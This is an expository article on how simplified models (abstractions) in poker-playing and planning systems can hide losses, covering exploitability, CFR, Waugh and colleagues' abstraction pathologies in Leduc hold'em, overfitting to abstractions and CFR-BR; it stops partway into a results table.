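# How simplified internal models create hidden failures in capable decision-making systems

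## Acting on a simplified model

In artificial intelligence and game theory, a simplified model is a smaller or cruder version of a decision problem that a system solves because it cannot solve the real one. A route planner uses one when it treats a city as a list of junctions with an average driving time between them. A poker program uses one when it treats bets of 99 and 101 chips as the same, and a robot uses one when it predicts the path of its arm from a few thousand recorded movements. The results are often very good, but the system compares its options only inside the model, so whatever the model leaves out has no influence on the choice.

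To act on a simplified model, a designer or a learning algorithm first simplifies the problem. A program then solves the simplified version, ideally finding the best possible solution to it. Finally, the system matches the real situation to the corresponding one in the model and does what the solution prescribes there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes this as the standard approach to large games with hidden information. The paper calls the simplified game an *abstraction* and the resulting strategy a *blueprint*.

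Applying a simplified model's solution to the real problem can go wrong even when the model was solved perfectly. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the example of an opponent who bets 12,000 chips against a program whose model contains only bets of 10,000 and 15,000. The program has to act as if it faced one of those two bets, or blend its answers to both. Either way, it misjudges the size of the call relative to the pot, and good poker depends on that ratio.

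*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes two obvious ways to make a game smaller. One is *merging situations*, where the model represents several different situations as one, so the system must behave identically in all of them. Sometimes this does not affect the quality of play. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of private cards, but before any public card appears, all that matters about the suits is whether they match. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) therefore counts only 169 distinct pairs. Usually, though, merging removes differences that matter. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues sorted a player's possible cards into ten equal groups at each betting round, using a measure of winning chances that gives a bonus to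 hands with uncertain prospects, but hands in the same group can still call for different play.

The other way is *removing actions*, as when a model allows three bet sizes where the rules allow thousands. Outside games, it is hard to avoid a further simplification, *approximating the dynamics*, which means replacing the true rules of cause and effect with an estimate. A poker program can be given the exact contents of the deck, but a robot must estimate the true model from data, as *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, notes. Merging and removal start with a correct description and discard part of it, whereas an estimated model may never have been correct anywhere.

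### A game small enough to solve

Much of the exact evidence on this subject comes from poker, because researchers know its rules completely and can measure in chips how much a player loses by simplifying. The smallest useful example is Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King. Player one may check (decline to bet) or bet one chip. After a check, player two has the same choice. After a bet, the other player either calls, matching the chip, or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

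Kuhn poker is a *two-player zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player holding the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. Those two possibilities belong to one *information set*, a set of game situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player. A *strategy* assigns a probability to every available action at each of a player's information sets. These probabilities cannot differ between situations in the same set, because players cannot act on a card they haven't seen.

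A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to exploit weak poker players, lists the equilibria of Kuhn poker. Player two always bets or calls with the King. With the Queen, player two checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the Jack, player two folds to a bet but bluffs one time in three after a check. Player one has many equilibrium strategies, because they can bluff with the Jack anywhere from never to one time in three if they adjust the rest of their play to match. In every equilibrium, player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. This average result is the *value* of the game to player one, and no opponent can do better against player two's equilibrium strategy, even by knowing it.

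Player two calls with one Queen in three so that player one has nothing to gain from bluffing more. At that rate, player one loses exactly one chip on average with a Jack, whether bluffing or giving up. Now suppose player two folds every Queen to a bet but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium. Player one's *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy, is then to bet every Jack. The bluff wins one chip against a Queen and loses two against a King, so the average loss with a Jack falls from one chip to half a chip. Player one holds the Jack in a third of all hands, so the gain is 1/6 of a chip per hand, which turns player one's average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into an average win of 1/9.

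That sixth of a chip is the *exploitability* of player two's strategy: how much more it loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. In the notation of Waugh and colleagues, the exploitability of a strategy σ₂ for player two is

b₁(σ₂) − v*

where b₁(σ₂) is what player one earns with a best response to σ₂ and v* is the value of the game to player one. Here it is 1/9 − (−1/18) = 1/6. Poker researchers usually report such losses in thousandths of a bet. A *millibet* is a thousandth of a small bet, and for a sense of scale, someone who folds every hand of two-player limit hold'em loses 750 millibets per hand, by the reckoning of Zinkevich and colleagues.

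Anyone can check Kuhn poker by hand, but the usual tool for larger games is *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR. The program plays against itself repeatedly. At every information set, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play (the "regret"), and it favours actions in proportion to their positive regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to this average.

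### Decisions without an opponent

Fix one poker player's strategy and the other player faces a single-agent problem, in which the opponent is just one more source of chance. Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a compact version. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, much as a strategy does in a game. The *value* of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

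v_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets γ by supposing that at every step the agent has a 1−γ chance of permanently entering a dead state with no rewards. The agent would then collect rewards for 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for a little over a third of its full value.

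A system uses its internal *world model* to predict the results of its actions. The *transition model* is the part that gives the probability of each next state after an action. If the transition model is wrong, a planner still computes a value for every policy it considers, and may do so without arithmetic errors, but it is computing how well each policy would do in the modeled world rather than the real one.

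A designer can also simplify the planning horizon. *POMRL* distinguishes the discount factor used to evaluate the agent from the one the agent uses to plan, and finds that when data are scarce, the best planning horizon is shorter than the task's own. An agent with an inaccurate model can therefore do better if it deliberately plans less far ahead. The best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

### Why systems have to simplify

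Two-player limit Texas hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Bets have a fixed size, and each round allows at most four, so Johanson could count the game's information sets by multiplying the ways to deal the cards by the possible betting sequences. In the first round, 1,326 private hands times 8 betting situations gives 10,608 information sets. The four rounds together have 3.194×10¹⁴ information sets and 3.162×10¹⁷ game states. Merging hands that differ only in irrelevant suits reduces the information sets to 1.38×10¹³. Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at each of these, which would take 523 terabytes of working memory.

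In 2015 a team essentially solved limit hold'em by compressing the stored numbers and running a faster variant of CFR on 200 computers for 68 days. Researchers no longer needed a lossy simplification of the game.

In no-limit hold'em, by contrast, a player may bet any whole number of dollars up to everything they have. Since 2010, programs at the Annual Computer Poker Competition have played a version with forced opening bets (blinds) of $50 and $100 and $20,000 per player. Johanson counts 6.31×10¹⁶⁴ states and 6.38×10¹⁶¹ information sets in this version. Standard CFR would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes). Better hardware won't help, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

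These figures exaggerate how complicated the game is. In 2009 the competition used blinds of $1 and $2 and gave each player $400, which is also 200 big blinds. That game has about 1.4×10⁵¹ states. Dividing the same stack into smaller units multiplied the count by more than 10¹¹³, but it can hardly have made poker that much more complicated. Johanson doubts that a player with a $20,000 stack gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. Most of the distinctions in no-limit hold'em are surely safe to drop, but it is hard to know which ones, and solving even the 2009 game exactly would require over 10²⁴ yottabytes of storage.

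Outside games, the argument is more general and less precise. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and must act on a limited understanding of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues for this almost on logical grounds alone, since an agent that is part of its environment necessarily has less capacity than the environment.

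*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also presents the opposing view that some underlying function produces reality, that larger models will approximate it ever more closely, and that an agent trained inside a good enough approximation should cope with the real world straight away. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A model can keep improving indefinitely and still be smaller than the world, which does no harm if what it omits makes no difference to the decision. The capacity argument establishes that a model will omit something, but finding out whether the omission matters requires examining particular systems.

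### When the loss is hidden

A designer has two natural ways to check such a system. One is the model's own evaluation, such as the strategy's exploitability within the abstraction or the value the planner computes for its policy. The other is ordinary testing, in which the system plays the available opponents or runs in familiar kinds of situations. A *hidden failure* is a loss that neither check reveals.

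Kuhn poker is small enough to show such a failure exactly. Suppose a model of the game removes one action, so that player one can't open with a bet when holding the Jack. A bet into player two's Queen can then only come from the King, so folding every Queen is correct. The strategy from before, which has an exploitability of 1/6 of a chip in the full game, becomes an equilibrium strategy in the model, with zero exploitability. Testing it against people who never open with a bluff doesn't reveal the weakness either, because player two wins at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any such opponent, which is all that a true equilibrium strategy guarantees. Against someone who bets every Jack, player two loses 1/9 of a chip per hand on average.

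Nobody would build that model, since bluffing is central to the game, but the builders of serious poker programs had the same two checks and knew their limits. The ten-group abstraction of Zinkevich and colleagues reduced limit hold'em from 3.19×10¹⁴ information sets to 5.73×10⁷. After two billion iterations of CFR, their strategy was exploitable by only 2.2 millibets per hand within the abstract game. They could not compute its exploitability in the full game, and they warned that a strategy from outside the abstraction might still beat it. The 2.2 figure measures how close the solver came to an equilibrium of the abstract game. A much coarser abstraction, with five groups per round, scored 3.4 in its own abstract game. These figures are almost no help in predicting how either strategy would fare against an opponent who doesn't group hands together.

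So they played matches against strong existing programs. Winning these matches is reasonable evidence of strength, but beating one opponent doesn't guarantee beating the next. Luck also affects the results. By their estimate, a player who is better by 10 millibets per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Matches also don't reveal a weakness that no opponent in the test group happens to attack. Where there is no opponent, nobody searches for the weakness, but the system may still run into it when circumstances move *off-distribution*, outside the mix of situations and behaviour on which the model was fitted or tested.

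Using a more detailed model is the obvious remedy, and Schmid reports that it tends to give stronger play in practice. But Waugh and colleagues found that adding detail can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable.

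## Why a more detailed game model can give a worse strategy

In the early years of the annual competition for poker programs, the team that had solved the largest abstract game won, roughly speaking, every time. Waugh and colleagues point out that this record encouraged building and solving a finer model whenever algorithms or computers improved. This approach assumes that a strategy from a more detailed model is closer to perfect play in the full game. According to Waugh's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (2009), earlier papers had repeatedly stated this assumption and none had questioned it.

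Testing the assumption requires a definition of "more detailed". A *refinement* of an abstraction keeps every distinction and action of the coarser version and adds more. A model that tells Jacks, Queens and Kings apart refines one that lumps Jacks and Queens together, and a model with half-pot, pot-sized and all-in bets refines one with only pot-sized and all-in bets. But a model with twelve groups of hands doesn't refine one with ten if it lumps together two hands that the ten-group model keeps apart.

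A player who moves from a coarser game model to a finer one keeps every strategy they had, because they can ignore the extra information and never use the extra actions. So the best strategy available in the finer model must do at least as well in the full game as the best one available in the coarser model. But a solver looks for two strategies that are in equilibrium with each other inside the abstract game, where the opponent also has fewer options, rather than for the strategy that would do best in the full game.

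Waugh and colleagues split the assumption into stronger and weaker versions. *Strong monotonicity* holds if every equilibrium strategy of the finer abstract game is at most as exploitable in the full game as every equilibrium strategy of the coarser one. With ε for exploitability in the full game:

ε(σ_fine) ≤ ε(σ_coarse) for all equilibrium strategies σ_fine and σ_coarse

*Weak monotonicity* compares only the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of each abstract game:

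min ε(σ_fine) ≤ min ε(σ_coarse)

Most solvers come with no guarantee about which equilibrium they will find, so the plan of solving ever larger games depends on the strong version. Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples to both the strong and weak versions of the inequality, even when the refinement affects only one side. These include counterexamples to *player monotonicity*, where only the player's own side of the model gains detail, and to *opponent monotonicity*, where only the opponent's side does.

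### Two reversals in a small matrix game

The causes are easiest to see in a game with eight payoffs. The row player picks A or B while the column player picks a, b, c or d. The column player then pays the row player the amount in the table.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player's average income against each column is then:

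- against a: 7
- against b: 2 + 8p
- against c: 8 − 3p
- against d: 6p

A row player who wants a guarantee chooses p to make the lowest of these four numbers as high as possible. The lowest is 6p, which rises with p, until p reaches 8/9. After that it is 8 − 3p, which falls. The best choice is therefore p = 8/9, where the lowest number is 16/3, or about 5.33. This is the value of the full game. A row player who chooses B with probability 8/9 earns at least 5.33 on average, whatever the column player does.

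If the model gives the column player only a and b, the row player's guaranteed payoff in it is the lower of 7 and 2 + 8p, which is 7 once p reaches 5/8. Every p from 5/8 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium strategy of this abstract game, and a solver may return any of them. These strategies are not equally good in the full game. At p = 5/8, the column player can hold the row player to 3.75 by picking d. If the solver happens to return p = 8/9, the full game's equilibrium strategy, the row player is guaranteed 5.33.

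The next refinement adds c to the column player's options. The row player now has to balance b against c, which means setting 2 + 8p equal to 8 − 3p. This gives p = 6/11, the row player's only remaining equilibrium strategy in the abstract game. In the full game, the column player responds with d, and the row player gets 6 × 6/11, or about 3.27, which is less than even the worst equilibrium strategy of the coarser model guaranteed.

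| Columns in the model | Equilibrium p | Value in the model | Guaranteed in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The refined model gives a worse strategy because adding c gives the row player a reason to choose A more often, since A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. In the full game, A earns nothing against d, but the refined model leaves d out. Waugh and colleagues explain this in terms of the opponent, who has gained an action that makes the stronger strategies look less attractive but still lacks the one that would show the alternatives to be worse. If the designer had added d instead of c, the row player would have chosen B every time and been sure of earning 5.

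The table also shows that a model can predict the game's value more accurately and still give a worse strategy. Adding c lowered the predicted value from 7 to 6.36, closer to the true 5.33. A designer who judged the two models by these predictions would have chosen the one with the worse strategy.

In the first example, only the opponent gained an option. In the second, the player whose strategy we are evaluating gains one. Suppose the model allows the row player only B and the column player only c. The row player then chooses B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If the model also includes A, the row player switches to it entirely, because A earns 8 against c and B earns 5. The value in the model rises from 5 to 8, but the row player's guarantee in the full game falls from 5 to 0 because the column player can respond with d.

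Here the extra option let the row player exploit a weakness that only the modelled opponent has. A works well against someone who can only play c. With B alone, the row player could not exploit that restriction, so it did not come to depend on it.

### The same reversals in six-card poker

Such payoffs could seem contrived, so Waugh and colleagues turned to Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers were already using. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player pays a one-chip ante and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round follows. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins, and if neither matches, the higher private card wins. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. A millibet is a thousandth of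 a small bet, which is two chips, so someone who folds every hand loses 500 millibets per hand.

The game is small enough for a linear program to solve exactly. Waugh and colleagues computed an equilibrium of the abstract game for each pair of simplified views, one for each player. They then took player one's strategy from that equilibrium and calculated how much a best response in the full game would win against it. They did no sampling, so the figures contain no random error.

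They first simplified the cards. For the shared card, every simplified view recorded only whether it matched the private card. Some views merged all three ranks of the private card, some merged two, and some kept all three separate. The table gives selected results for player one in millibets per hand. The last column is from a further check that comes after the betting experiment.

| Player one's view | Player two's view | Strategy the solver found | Best equilibrium strategy |
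|---|---|---|---|
| all ranks merged | all ranks merged | 755.8 | 710.1 |
| Queen and King merged | Queen and King merged | 440.6 | 440.6 |
| Jack and Queen merged | Jack and Queen merged | 272.2 | 272.2 |
| Jack and Queen merged | ranks separate | 274.1 | 273.8 |
| ranks separate | Jack and Queen merged | 401.3 | 340.3 |
| ranks separate | ranks separate | 359.9 | 357.7 |
| full game | ranks separate | 491.0 | 482.7 |
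| all ranks merged | full game | 219.3 | 219.3 |
| Jack and Queen merged | full game | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| ranks separate | full game | 55.2 | 55.2 |

The model that merges Jacks with Queens for both players produces a strategy that is exploitable for 272.2 millibets per hand. Letting both players tell the two ranks apart raises that to 359.9, almost a third more. Competition teams made this kind of refinement every year when they gave both players a finer view of the cards.

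The same refined model does better than the version that merges Queens with Kings (440.6), and far better than the version that merges everything (755.8, which is worse than folding every hand). So whether separating the ranks helps depends on which of them the coarser model had merged. The effect of refining each player's view also depends on the order. If player two's view gains the distinction first, exploitability rises slightly, from 272.2 to 274.1, and then to 359.9 when player one's view gains it. If player one's view gains it first, exploitability rises to 401.3, then falls to 359.9 when player two's view gains it.

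The second experiment simplified the betting. In this no-limit version of Leduc hold'em, each player starts with 12 chips and can choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. A millibet is now a thousandth of one chip. The models allowed up to four sizes: half the pot, the whole pot, twice the pot and all-in. Waugh and colleagues chose the rule for converting bets missing from a model into ones it included so that a model with more bet sizes would be a true refinement of one with fewer. A common rule, rounding to the nearest size, does not ensure this.

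With all-in as the only bet for both players, player one's strategy was exploitable for 238.0 millibets per hand. Giving player one a pot-sized bet as well raised this to 246.2, and giving it to both players raised it to 373.3. Adding half-pot bets as a third size lowered it to 185.4, but adding double-pot bets instead gave 255.4, still worse than with all-in alone. All four sizes together brought it down to 94.0. The full game's equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so adding detail must eventually reduce exploitability, but any particular step before that may not.

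### Was the solver unlucky?

An abstract game can have many equilibria, and the coarser matrix game above showed how differently they can perform in the full game. Perhaps the refined poker models contained good equilibrium strategies and the solver happened to return bad ones. In that case, weak monotonicity could still hold.

To check, Waugh and colleagues wrote a second linear program. It searches only the strategies that achieve the abstract game's value, which are its equilibrium strategies, and picks the one that loses least to an opponent with every option of the full game. The last column of the table above shows the results. When both players can tell the three ranks apart, the best equilibrium strategy is exploitable for 357.7 millibets per hand, barely less than the 359.9 for the one the solver had found. The coarser model's best is exploitable for 272.2, so the reversal isn't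 explained by bad luck in which equilibrium the solver found.

In other models, exploitability depended a good deal on which equilibrium the solver happened to find. When player one had the full game's view and player two's view merged Queens with Kings, the solver's strategy was exploitable for 345.7 and the best equilibrium strategy for only 232.9. Choosing among equilibria can therefore reduce exploitability, but the program that does it needs a complete description of the opponent's options. A designer who could work with that description would not have needed to simplify the opponent in the first place.

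These best-case figures differ between sources. Waugh and colleagues corrected the table after the conference proceedings appeared, noting that the conclusions stayed the same. For the model in which only player one merges Jacks and Queens, the corrected paper gives 273.8 and Waugh's thesis gives 78.8. Weak player monotonicity fails with either number, because separating the two ranks for player one raises the best case to more than 350.

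### The one safe case

Both matrix examples depended on the model leaving out one of the column player's actions. Waugh and colleagues prove that if the model represents the opponent's side of the game in full, refining the player's own side can never make the strategy more exploitable.

Let S be the set of player one's strategies in the coarser model and S⁺ the set in the finer one. As noted above, S⁺ contains every strategy in S. For any strategy σ, let w(σ) be player one's worst-case payoff when player two may use any strategy in the full game. The exploitability of σ is v* − w(σ), where v* is the value of the full game.

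1. In both abstract games player two has every strategy of the full game. By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium strategy for player one is then one that makes w(σ) as large as possible within the available set.
2. The largest w(σ) in S⁺ is at least as large as the largest in S, because S⁺ contains S.
3. So the finer model's equilibrium strategy has at least as high a worst case as the coarser model's, and its exploitability is at most as high.

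The first step fails when the model also simplifies player two. The solver then maximises the worst case against the modelled opponent, which is never lower than the true worst case and may be much higher. A larger set of strategies gives the solver more chances to find one that scores well against the modelled opponent but not against the real one. In the second matrix example, A scores 8 against the first and 0 against the second. A lone decision-maker has no opponent to simplify, although merged states can mislead them in other ways.

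The proof also requires that players in the abstract game never forget what they knew earlier. Many practical poker abstractions break this condition to save computer memory, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them.

With an unsimplified opponent, the solver finds the least exploitable strategy available to player one under its simplified view. This lets us divide the Leduc losses into two parts. When player one merges Jacks and Queens, no strategy can do better than 69.0. The model that merges them for both players gave 272.2, so the other 203.2 comes from preparing for a simplified opponent. With the three ranks separate, the unavoidable part falls to 55.2, but the rest rises to 304.7. The refinement made a better strategy available, but it also made the solver choose a strategy much further from the best one available, and this second effect was several times larger.

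In the betting experiment, simplifying the opponent does far more harm than simplifying the player. A player one who can bet only all-in but prepares for an unrestricted opponent is exploitable for 5.7 millibets per hand. A player one with all 12 bet sizes who prepares for an opponent limited to all-in bets is exploitable for 247.7. When the cards are simplified instead, a player who cannot tell their own private card from any other during the first betting round, but prepares for an unsimplified opponent, is exploitable for 219.3. That is lower than any result Waugh and colleagues report for limit Leduc with a simplified opponent, including the best equilibrium strategies.

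In Leduc hold'em, almost all the danger came from simplifying the opponent, but the opponent's side is usually about half of the game. Standard CFR would need 523 terabytes for limit Texas hold'em, and would still need hundreds of terabytes if only the player's side were simplified. In no-limit hold'em, halving the game makes no practical difference. Leaving the opponent unsimplified becomes practical if the opponent has far fewer choices than the player, or if the solver can avoid storing the opponent's strategy. *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) reports that CFR-BR, which alternates between adjusting the player's strategy and computing the opponent's best response to it, needed only about 1.1 gigabytes for the unsimplified opponent in limit hold'em.

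In small games, one can use the theorem directly. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) applies it to Goofspiel, a game in which two players bid numbered cards for prize cards. Fujii hid up to four pieces of information from one player, such as the current prize or the score, left the other player's view complete, and approximately solved the five-card game for all sixteen combinations of hidden and visible information. Extra information raised the player's expected result, as the theorem predicts. The current prize and the remaining prizes mattered about three times as much as the opponent's remaining cards or the score. If Fujii had also hidden information from the opponent, the model alone could have made a piece of information appear harmful.

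### Models that grow by themselves

In the examples so far, a person chose each refinement, but algorithms that build their own abstract game can have the same problem. The *double oracle* algorithm starts with a few strategies for each player and solves the game limited to those strategies. It then finds each player's best response to that solution from all the strategies in the full game, adds these responses, and repeats. If it runs to the end, it reaches an equilibrium of the full game. Versions that learn the best responses by trial and error have done well in StarCraft and Stratego, but in games of that size people have to stop the process early.

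*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-strategy game to show why stopping early is risky. Both players begin with only the first strategy. The second beats it by 1, so exploitability summed over both players is 2. The algorithm then adds the second strategy for each player, and both switch to it completely. But the third strategy, which neither player has yet, beats the second by 2, so total exploitability rises to 4. Each added strategy was the best response to the opponent's current play, so choosing refinements intelligently doesn't prevent exploitability from rising.

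McAleer and colleagues return to the safe case by solving a separate game for each player, in which that player has only the strategies collected so far and the opponent has every strategy. In the example, the player now mixes the first strategy with the second in a ratio of two to one, and total exploitability falls to 4/3. Exploitability never rises from one round to the next, by essentially the same proof that Waugh and colleagues gave. The method also has the same drawback as theirs, which is that the games become too large to solve. For large games, McAleer and colleagues instead train an approximate best response alongside the player's strategy. This version tended not to raise exploitability in their experiments, but it has no guarantee.

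### How often it happens, and why matches don't show it

Waugh and colleagues expected such reversals to be common in larger poker games, because they had not designed Leduc hold'em or its abstractions to produce them. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, call the phenomenon rare. Neither group counted reversals systematically, but the Leduc figures allow a rough count. Among the simplified models that treat both players alike, there are 14 pairs in which one model refines the other, five with cards and nine with bets. In three of the 14, the finer model gave the more exploitable strategy. Refinement usually helped in this small sample, but reversals occurred about one time in five, so "rare" seems too reassuring.

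More detail also tended to help in newer experiments. Fu and colleagues built a three-round poker game and compared a way of grouping hands that ignores earlier rounds with a refinement that takes them into account. In the last round, the coarse version distinguished 3,957 classes of hands and the finer one 51,228. The finer version was clearly less exploitable, whether or not the opponent's view was simplified too. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, grouped hands in two no-limit hold'em endgames by their average chance of winning. Going from 20 groups to 100 cut exploitability from 3.4% of the pot to 1.0% in one endgame and from 10.9% to 2.6% in the other. These groupings are not strict refinements of each other, so they don't test monotonicity directly. The choice of groups can also matter more than the number. With 50 groups in the first endgame, exploitability ranged from 0.5%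 to 13% of the pot depending on the method of grouping. In full-size limit hold'em, however, Bard and colleagues found cases where more detail made the strategy worse.

Years of competitions had given no sign of reversals, which is puzzling if they are not especially rare. To investigate, Waugh ran a tournament among 25 Leduc strategies, nearly all from simplified models. Each strategy played both seats, so exploitability here is averaged over the two. Exploitability correlated only weakly with the final ranking, at 0.15 when total winnings decided the order and 0.30 when the weakest strategy was eliminated after each round. The true equilibrium strategy lost to no other strategy and won the elimination contest, but it came only fourth in total winnings because other strategies won more from the weak ones.

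Waugh's explanation is that most strong poker programs don't look for weaknesses in their opponents. They play a fixed, balanced strategy and profit when the other side makes an outright mistake, meaning a choice when another would do at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Strategies from finer models tend to contain fewer of these mistakes, so they win more matches.

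The tournament included the strategies from the two card models in the first experiment. The strategy that separates all three ranks was more exploitable than the one that merges Jacks and Queens (320.4 versus 266.5 millibets per hand), but it finished ahead of that strategy in both formats.

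## What simplification did to full-size poker programs

Waugh and colleagues ran their experiments on Leduc hold'em, which has only six cards, so their results could not show how often refinements backfire in full-size poker. Checking that requires a best response in the full game, and the usual way to compute one visits every game state. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, this would take ten years even at three billion states per second. In 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, introduced a method that cut the time to about a day.

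### An exact test for limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues' algorithm tracks only the bets and the public cards, and evaluates all 1,326 private hands together at each point. The player under test cannot see the attacker's cards, so that player's probabilities are the same whatever the attacker holds, and the program looks them up only once. They estimate that this alone made the computation about 110 times faster. At the end of a hand, only the order of strength matters, so sorting the hands and going through the list once gives the same payoffs as comparing every pair, and is 7.7 times faster. Treating interchangeable suits as one makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces, which take 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72. None of these steps is an approximation, so the result is exact.

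The table shows seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Exploitability is in milliblinds per hand (thousandths of a big blind), averaged over the two seats. In limit hold'em a big blind equals a small bet, so a milliblind is the same as a millibet. The middle column gives each program's match result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
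|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

All seven programs were less exploitable than a player who folds every hand, which loses 750 milliblinds per hand, or one who always calls, which can lose 1,163. But a perfect attacker would win at least 135 per hand from any of them, while a strong professional aims to win about 50. Four programs lost fewer than 10 milliblinds per hand to Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. Rockhopper itself was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven, won the event that ranked programs by total winnings. Its builders had accepted higher exploitability to get better results against weak opponents.

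Computing a best response requires knowing the program's whole strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without this knowledge probably could not win as much.

They also tested whether larger abstractions helped. The University of Alberta's competition programs became steadily less exploitable over four years as their abstractions grew. For each of four ways of grouping hands, using more groups also made the programs less exploitable. Two of these comparisons were strict refinements: one split each of five groups in two, and the other did the same with six. The improvement was small but consistent. Reversals like those in Leduc therefore seem uncommon in the abstractions people used for limit hold'em. Two strict refinements are a small sample, though, and Bard and colleagues later found exceptions in the same game.

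### Solving the model too well

CFR improves its strategy gradually, so Johanson and colleagues could also measure the exploitability of its intermediate strategies. In the abstract game, exploitability kept falling, as theory predicts. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly for the rest of the run. They call this *overfitting*, after the machine-learning problem in which a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

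*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports the exploitability in the full game of strategies computed in two abstractions, each with 57 million information sets. One abstraction used ten groups of hands per round, like that of Zinkevich and colleagues. Its strategy's exploitability fell to 277 milliblinds per hand after 45 minutes on 48 processors, then rose to 305. The other strategy's fell to 241, then rose to 289. The strategy of Zinkevich and colleagues was similar to the first, so its exploitability in the full game was probably more than a hundred times the 2.2 milliblinds per hand they measured inside the abstract game.

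The matrix game from the previous section shows how further solving can do harm. When the model gives the column player only c, A earns 8 and B earns 5. CFR starts by playing A and B half the time each, then plays only A because A earns more. B's share of the average strategy is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/20 after ten.

| Rounds of solving | Loss to a best response in the model | Guaranteed in the full game |
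|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The first column of results approaches zero, as intended. The guarantee also approaches zero, because the real column player can answer A with d. In poker, early solving probably removes mistakes that any opponent would exploit, so both measures improve. Later progress would come increasingly from adapting to an opponent who cannot tell certain hands apart.

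Stopping early would avoid the rise, but nothing in the abstract game shows when to stop. It would also recover only 28 milliblinds in one of these abstractions and 48 in the other, even though far better strategies were available in both.

### Training against an unsimplified opponent

Simplification is safe in only one case, when the model leaves the opponent unsimplified, and CFR-BR makes that case practical in limit hold'em. If the opponent learns by CFR, the program must store totals for every information set. CFR-BR instead has the opponent play a best response, which depends only on the strategy it faces at that moment, so the program can compute it for one part of the game, use it and discard it.

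At each step, the practical version of CFR-BR deals the first four public cards at random. From the fourth card on, it computes an exact best response for the opponent and updates the simplified player's strategy against it. An exact best response in the first two betting rounds would require going through every possible later deal, so in those rounds the opponent learns by ordinary CFR, still without merging any hands that differ in strategy. Johanson and colleagues prove that the player's average strategy approaches the least exploitable one that the abstraction can express, which rules out both reversals and overfitting once the method has converged.

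CFR-BR was first tested on a two-round version of hold'em, small enough for ordinary CFR to solve with an unsimplified opponent. With five groups of hands, CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 milliblinds per hand when both players were simplified, and 81 when the opponent was not. CFR-BR also reached 81. It was then applied to the full game.

| Abstraction in limit hold'em | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
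|---|---|---|---|
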